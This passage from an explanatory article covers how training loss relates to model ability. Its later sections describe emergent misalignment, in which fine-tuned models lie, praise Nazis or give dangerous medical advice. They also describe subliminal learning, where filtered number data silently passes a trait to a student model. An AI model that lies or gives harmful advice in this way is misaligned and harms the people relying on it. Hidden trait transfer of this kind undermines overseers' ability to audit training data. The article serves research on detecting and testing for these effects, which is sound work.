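In four of the five cases, the network with the lowest pretraining loss was not the best one to fine-tune. Han and colleagues tested only a few values of weight decay, so the exact best values are uncertain. But the weight decay that worked best after fine-tuning was never lower than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. If the differences were only noise, we would expect some to go the other way.

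Higher weight decay may make a network easier to adapt. In reported measurements, it made the hidden representations easier to separate with a straight boundary and reduced overfitting to the pretraining data. These changes could explain why the network fine-tunes better, but they may not be the cause.

### Training for too long

Longer pretraining can lower the loss and still make a network less useful. It lowered the loss of LaBraM, a network for electrical recordings of the brain, from 6.214 to 6.079, but accuracy also fell, from 59.05% to 57.07%. A drop of 2 points could be variation between random seeds, so it would take more tests to show that training went on too long.

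Springer and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned two checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions, and the one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They argue that the network becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights as pretraining goes on, so when fine-tuning changes the weights by a given amount, it does more damage to what the network has already learned.

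The opposite can happen during fine-tuning, where held-out loss can rise without the answers getting worse. O'Neill and colleagues trained on the same 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight passes. Held-out loss was lowest at about two passes in every case, and by eight passes it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The graded quality of the answers stayed the same or improved.

The logarithm in the loss makes this possible. In the following invented example, two checkpoints answer five questions with two options each.

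| Question | Early: probability of the right answer | Early: loss | Late: probability of the right answer | Late: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| **Average loss** | | **0.71** | | **1.51** |
| **Accuracy** | **40%** | | **80%** | |

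The late checkpoint gets twice as many questions right, but its loss is more than twice as high. Its gains on the first four questions lower the total loss by 1.96, and its confident mistake on the fifth raises it by 5.99. Both checkpoints get the fifth question wrong, so the late checkpoint's extra confidence there doesn't affect accuracy.

One can check for this by dividing the network's scores for the possible answers by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes every prediction less confident without changing which answer comes first. If a constant chosen on one half of the held-out data removes most of the rise in loss on the other half, the network has mainly become overconfident. Overconfidence does no harm if a program only uses the top answer, but it could be serious if a doctor relies on the stated probability.

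Many users of O'Neill and colleagues' models would still have been wrong to ignore the rising loss. In about half of the cases, the IFEval score fell as the number of passes increased. For Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning on the support task, it fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. The loss didn't measure this damage reliably either. A model trained for eight passes at a constant learning rate had a slightly lower held-out loss than one trained with a decaying rate (0.13 versus 0.14), but a much lower IFEval score (0.15 versus 0.39). That comparison used only one pair of runs.

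### Networks that act

Held-out loss can be even more misleading for a network that controls a machine. In a 2026 study of policies for a robot arm, those with lower held-out loss performed worse in use.

A policy can have a lower loss than another and still do worse at the task. Suppose people demonstrate how to steer around an obstacle, and half of them go left (−1) and half go right (+1). The loss is the squared difference between the policy's steering and the demonstrator's. A policy that always goes left is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average loss is 2. A policy that always goes straight ahead (0) hits the obstacle, but it is only ever off by 1, so its average loss is 1.

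Mistakes also add up when a network takes a series of actions. Held-out loss measures each action from a position that a demonstrator reached, but in use the network's own actions determine where it goes next. If a network has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the demonstrated path and can't find its way back, it fails in 63% of attempts that last 100 steps. A network that makes twice as many mistakes but recovers from them could succeed nearly every time. If the recorded demonstrations contain no recoveries, the loss can't measure this ability.

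### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how widely the losses varied. Suppose that a benchmark score falls by $b$ points for each unit that the loss rises, that the losses of the compared runs have a standard deviation of $s$, and that noise with a standard deviation of $n$ points affects each score. The correlation between loss and score is then

$$-\frac{bs}{\sqrt{b^2s^2 + n^2}}$$

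In another result from Chen and colleagues, replacing AdamW with Muon lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised the average score by 2.3 points, which gives a realistic slope of about 80 points per unit of loss. The table is based on this slope and an assumed noise of 2 points.

| Standard deviation of the losses | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.97 |
| 0.03 | −0.77 |
| 0.01 | −0.37 |
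| 0.004 | −0.16 |

The relation between loss and ability looks almost perfect in a study of very different models and almost absent in a study of similar ones. Qin and colleagues' models differed greatly. At 20 training tokens per weight, their fitted formula gives a loss of about 6.8 for the smallest network and 2.7 for the largest. O'Neill and colleagues' learning rates differed by a factor of 30 or more, so some of their fine-tuned models were probably well below the best. Their scores were also noisy, because a pass rate measured on 200 prompts has a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points. The true relation within a group may therefore be stronger than the reported correlations.

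At 80 points per unit of loss, the 0.004 difference between AdamW and Nexus would correspond to a gain of 0.3 points, but the average score rose by 3.2. This suggests that the change of training recipe mattered as well as the narrow range of losses. Qin and colleagues mostly varied the size of the network and the amount of text, and adjusted the other settings to minimise the loss. Nexus and higher weight decay also affect which solution training reaches among many with similar losses, and those solutions can perform differently on new tasks.

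The remaining disagreement is about what people measured. The Alice AI Team's rankings improved when the team changed the text, and part of the benefit of Nexus was visible in the loss on other text, so loss on well-chosen data was still informative in these cases. Loss is less likely to help when the network will be fine-tuned or has to deal with the results of its own actions, because it measures the network as it is now, on data that somebody else produced.

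### Choosing a checkpoint

These findings suggest using loss to narrow the field and other tests to make the final choice:

1. Decide what the network is for, and set aside some test questions that nobody will look at until the end. Include tests of any existing abilities that it must keep.
2. Collect held-out text that resembles each intended use, in addition to the usual held-out set. Check on a few older models that a lower loss on this text goes with better scores. If there are several candidate sets, choose between them with one group of models and check the choice with another.
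3. Lower the learning rate to near zero on a copy of each checkpoint before comparing them, unless training has already done so. Measure all the losses with the same program, in bits per byte if the tokenisers differ.
4. Drop the checkpoints that are clearly worse, and keep any whose gap to the best could be noise between seeds. At the noise level that Kim and colleagues measured, that means a gap of up to about 0.023. If the recipes differ in optimiser, weight decay or length of training, keep a wider range, because the best network may not have the lowest loss.
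5. Test the remaining checkpoints on the intended tasks, using the same questions for all of them. If exactly one of two checkpoints is right on 10% of 1,000 questions, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 2 points.
6. If the network is going to be fine-tuned, fine-tune each remaining checkpoint on a small sample with two or three learning rates, and compare the results. If it will control something, run it in a simulator or under supervision and count the successes.
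7. Test the winner once on the questions set aside at the start, since the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If no checkpoint is clearly better than the others, choose the one with the lowest loss on the text closest to the intended use.

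## What fine-tuning loss says about behaviour outside the training data

Fine-tuning a language model often takes only a few thousand examples of one kind of task. The loss measures how well the model predicts the answers in those examples, but every update also changes weights that the model uses for other prompts. A model fine-tuned to write code may therefore start to answer questions about marriage or money differently, and the fine-tuning loss does not measure those answers.

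### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples that answered programming requests with insecure code, which the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment and found that 7.5% of the model's answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a model fine-tuned on secure code.

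Betley and colleagues also trained a control model on the same insecure answers, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned in their tests. They hypothesized that a harmless purpose explains the answers without malicious intent.

Comparing the two training losses wouldn't reveal this difference in behaviour. The control run would probably start at a lower loss, because a request for insecure code makes the flaws easier to predict, but that gap only measures how much the request helps the model predict the code.

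Even the control's good behaviour depended on how the test questions were presented. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the control data with seven seeds. On the standard questions, almost none of its answers were misaligned. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, with a note about legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. In GPT-4o the effect was much weaker, at 0.3%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise concludes that the control data's harmless purpose reduces misalignment to varying degrees but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

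### The narrow solution and the general one

If a model is fine-tuned only on medical questions with harmful answers, it can fit the data either by giving harmful advice on medical questions alone or by giving it on every subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) investigates why training tends to find the second, broader solution. Experts surveyed before this result was known had failed to predict it.

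After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. It was still broadly misaligned when good advice on other subjects made up five-sixths of the data. With twelve good examples for each bad one, the general misalignment disappeared, but the rate of bad medical advice also fell below 5%.

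The team obtained the narrow solution by adding a KL penalty to the loss:

$$L = \text{CE}_{\text{medical}} + w\,\text{KL}_{\text{other}}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the bad medical advice. The second measures how far the model's predictions on other subjects, such as finance, have moved from those of the original model. With a large enough weight $w$, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

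With a smaller weight, some models also seemed to have no general misalignment. But the misalignment appeared when the team scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made to the models' weights. These models had learned the general solution too weakly for it to show in their answers.

To compare the two solutions fairly, the team accounted for the size of each update (the total change from the original model) by scaling it up and down and measuring the loss on the medical training data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, typically with a smaller update. This held for LoRA adapters of two sizes and for a single vector added to the model's internal activity.

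They tested stability by mixing noise into the update $x$:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

The noise $y$ is at right angles to $x$. If $x$ and $y$ have the same length, $x'$ has that length too, so the noise changes only the direction of the update. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, $x'$ keeps 80% of the original update. At every noise level, the loss of the narrow solution rose more than that of the general one, so the general solution was also flatter in the sense of the previous section.

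The narrow solution had to satisfy two terms, which could explain why it did worse on the first. The team's last test partly addresses this objection. They removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution. Training could then have moved to a better narrow solution if one had been easy to reach, but the model returned to the general solution and became broadly misaligned again.

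The general solution has a lower loss even on medical questions. The team conjectures that this is because a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and cross-entropy penalises it heavily when it is wrong. In an invented example, the general model gives every harmful training token a probability of 0.8. The narrow model gives these tokens a probability of 0.79 on 95% of the questions. On the other 5%, such as a question about jaw pain that could be dental, it doesn't clearly classify the question as medical and gives the harmful token a probability of only 0.09.

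| | Loss on clear questions | Loss on doubtful questions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Narrow model | 0.24 | 2.41 | 0.34 |

Giving harmful advice on other subjects doesn't raise the general model's training loss, because the training data contains no questions about them. However, language models are good at recognising medical questions, so it is uncertain how often they are unsure whether a question is medical. The conjecture also doesn't explain why a model has a single internal direction that produces so many kinds of harmful answer. Soligo and colleagues found that this direction affects the model's predictions on pretraining-like text more than the narrow one does, which suggests that the model learned it before fine-tuning.

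### Training loss as a guide to misalignment

If the general solution has the lower loss, misalignment should increase as the training loss falls. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* with Microsoft's Phi-4 and two Qwen models with 32 billion weights each, using data that included insecure code and bad advice on medicine, finance and car maintenance. In most cases, the models' answers became more harmful as the training loss fell, and the relation was roughly logarithmic, so each halving of the loss went with a similar increase in harm. In some cases, such as Phi-4 on financial advice, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off.

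They then looked for exceptions by training one Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Another language model scored alignment on a scale from 0 to 100. An exception would be a run with both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than some other run. The table shows the largest such advantage in alignment score on questions from a harmfulness benchmark.

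| Number of test questions | Largest advantage of a lower-loss run | Correlation between loss and alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 points | 0.44 |
| 50 | 9.1 points | 0.35 |
| 100 | 4.1 points | 0.68 |
| 320 | 1.5 points | 0.84 |

With 24 questions, one run seemed both better trained and much better behaved than another. With 320 questions, that advantage almost vanished, so it was probably noise. Across the runs, higher training loss correlated with better alignment.

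This is only weak evidence that no well-behaved, low-loss solution exists. Zhang and colleagues searched with one model and one dataset, and cyclic schedules with the same learning rate produced very similar loss curves. The team acknowledges that the runs may all have found the same solution. The narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues found isn't a counterexample, because its training loss was higher.

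A low loss on good answers does not guarantee good behaviour either. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. This caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein studied when misalignment appears during training by fine-tuning 12 open models on insecure code, most with two seeds, and comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others did with only one seed, so one run without misalignment doesn't show that a training recipe is safe.

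In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint at which no misalignment was detectable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar order when researchers raised the share of bad code in the training data, with insecure code appearing at a slightly lower share than broad misalignment. These results do not establish that stopping training when the loss flattens would prevent misalignment.

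Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice don't follow this pattern. On average, their last checkpoint without detectable misalignment came after only 38.6% of the total fall in training loss. The figure ranged from 4.4% for one model to 72.4% for another, and one model had no such checkpoint. So no fixed fraction of the fall in loss marks a safe stopping point. The medical answers resemble the behaviour that the test measures, which is probably why the models learn both together.

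Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if 720 scored answers showed no statistically significant difference from the control. A checkpoint they counted as safe could still have differed from the control by an amount too small for this test to detect.

### Gradient size as a warning

Most training programs also log the size of the gradient. In the Marin run described earlier, large gradients typically came before loss spikes, so they might also be an early sign of misalignment. In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition to misalignment while training a very small LoRA adapter.

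In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found no reliable signal when they trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Within the phases, they saw no clear spike in the gradient except one near step 200, which they considered spurious. The gradient also spiked around step 700, when the data changed from risky to safe, and around step 1,400, when it changed back. It therefore spiked both when training began to repair the model and when training began to harm it again.

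The direction in which the adapter moved changed suddenly near step 200 in the first phase, but no such turn was observed in the later phases. Across training, these internal changes didn't consistently match changes in the model's answers.

The experiment also shows that a superficial property of the data, in this case answer length, can mislead researchers. At first, the model seemed to recover after just 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the team matched their lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

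A 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch suggests why the gradient is a poor guide. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in the model's behaviour, and alignment worsened last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. If that is typical, most of the gradient comes from learning things like tone and format, and the gradient could peak and decline before the model gives many harmful answers.

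### Subliminal learning

In the cases so far, reading the training data would at least have shown that the answers were harmful or odd. Cloud and colleagues described a case in 2025 where reading the data doesn't help. They gave a model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the sequences. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows the same procedure with 10,000 samples and tests each student on 50 questions about its preferences.

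Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. Here is a simplified version. Let $\delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

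$$\Delta = \eta J^{\mathsf{T}} J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step can't have a component that points against the teacher's change, $\delta$. If $\delta$ was a small gradient step towards the trait, the student also moves towards the trait, or at least not away from it, even if the number prompts are unrelated to the trait.

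A model with two weights, $w$ and $v$, shows why the loss can't identify the trait. Suppose $w$ is the model's preference for cats and its output on number prompts is $2w + v$. The teacher's $w$ is 0.1 higher than the student's, so its number output is 0.2 higher. After one training step with a learning rate of 0.1, the student's loss falls from 0.02 to 0.005, and its preference for cats rises by 0.04.

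Another student's number output starts at the same value but equals $-2w + v$. The same step again lowers its loss from 0.02 to 0.005, but its liking for cats falls by 0.04. The two students have identical losses, but the trait moves in opposite directions because their weights connect to their outputs differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the teacher and the student must share the structures that turn a preference into a shift in the numbers.

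But the sharing doesn't have to be exact. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many pairs of Pythia models with 160 million weights. It measured how much the probability of the teacher's favourite animal rose in each student, and counted the students that scored higher than every control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
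|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance alone would rarely put more than 5% of students above every control, so some transfer took place even between models that shared neither their initial weights nor their data order, though it was far weaker. The last column overstates this transfer because it leaves out the students that didn't beat the controls. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different designs.

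A further experiment tested what carries the trait by replacing the numbers in the training sequences with random ones that followed the frequencies of the teacher's numbers but had no connection to the prompt or to each other. Training on these sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models. A student that lowers its loss by learning how often each number occurs may therefore also be picking up a preference for an animal.

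Held-out loss on ordinary text doesn't reveal the preference either. It rose as the students trained longer on the numbers, but it also rose for control students, which learned from an unbiased teacher and did not acquire the preference.

In another experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token of ordinary text. The teacher's probabilities for animal names were an obvious way the trait could transfer, so Tang and colleagues removed those tokens from the loss. Transfer fell sharply but did not disappear.

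The mechanism behind subliminal learning is still disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of Pythia's weights with plain gradient descent.

### Testing a fine-tuned model

When a fine-tuning loss falls, we can infer that the model has become better at predicting the training answers. If those answers are known to be harmful, a lower loss is also a reason to expect more harmful behaviour outside the training data, at least when comparing runs of one model on one dataset. But a low loss can't show that a model is safe. We have to test it on other prompts to find out how it behaves there.

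The most useful comparison for a model fine-tuned on harmful answers is a control run, in which the same starting model learns harmless answers of similar length to the same prompts. Without a control, it's hard to separate the effect of the harmful content from changes that any fine-tuning would cause. Both kinds of run should be repeated with several random seeds.

Some test questions should be unrelated to the training data in subject but similar to it in form. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when it was instructed to answer in the form of a Python string. For subliminal learning, the questions should also cover traits related to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a student can acquire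 a related trait instead, which a test for the teacher's own trait would miss.

The number and choice of questions matter too. If none of 800 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be about 0.4%, and this limit applies only to questions like those in the test. In the original study of insecure code, the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers selected afterwards as interesting, but 6% on the 48 questions they chose in advance. Harmful answers and false ones also need separate tests. Schreiber and Goldstein found broad misalignment or a loss of truthfulness in 15 cases, but found both in only five of them.

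If an earlier checkpoint seems safe, one can test it with instructions that invite bad behaviour. One of the instructions Schreiber and Goldstein used told their models to be evil. Given that instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1, stopped early, gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to its secure-code control (36%) than to the fully trained model (74%). Qwen3-235B, stopped early, behaved much more like its fully trained version across several such instructions. Stopping early may have prevented the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

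Tests on the weights can reveal traits that nobody thought to ask about. Scaling up the fine-tuning update, as Soligo and colleagues did, can bring out behaviour that is too weak to notice at normal strength. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a student's trait by comparing its LoRA update with directions that stand for particular words in the original model. The method doesn't require the training data, which is useful when somebody else trained the model. The internal signs that Rao and colleagues tracked did not reliably match behaviour, so a trait found in the weights still needs confirming with questions about it.
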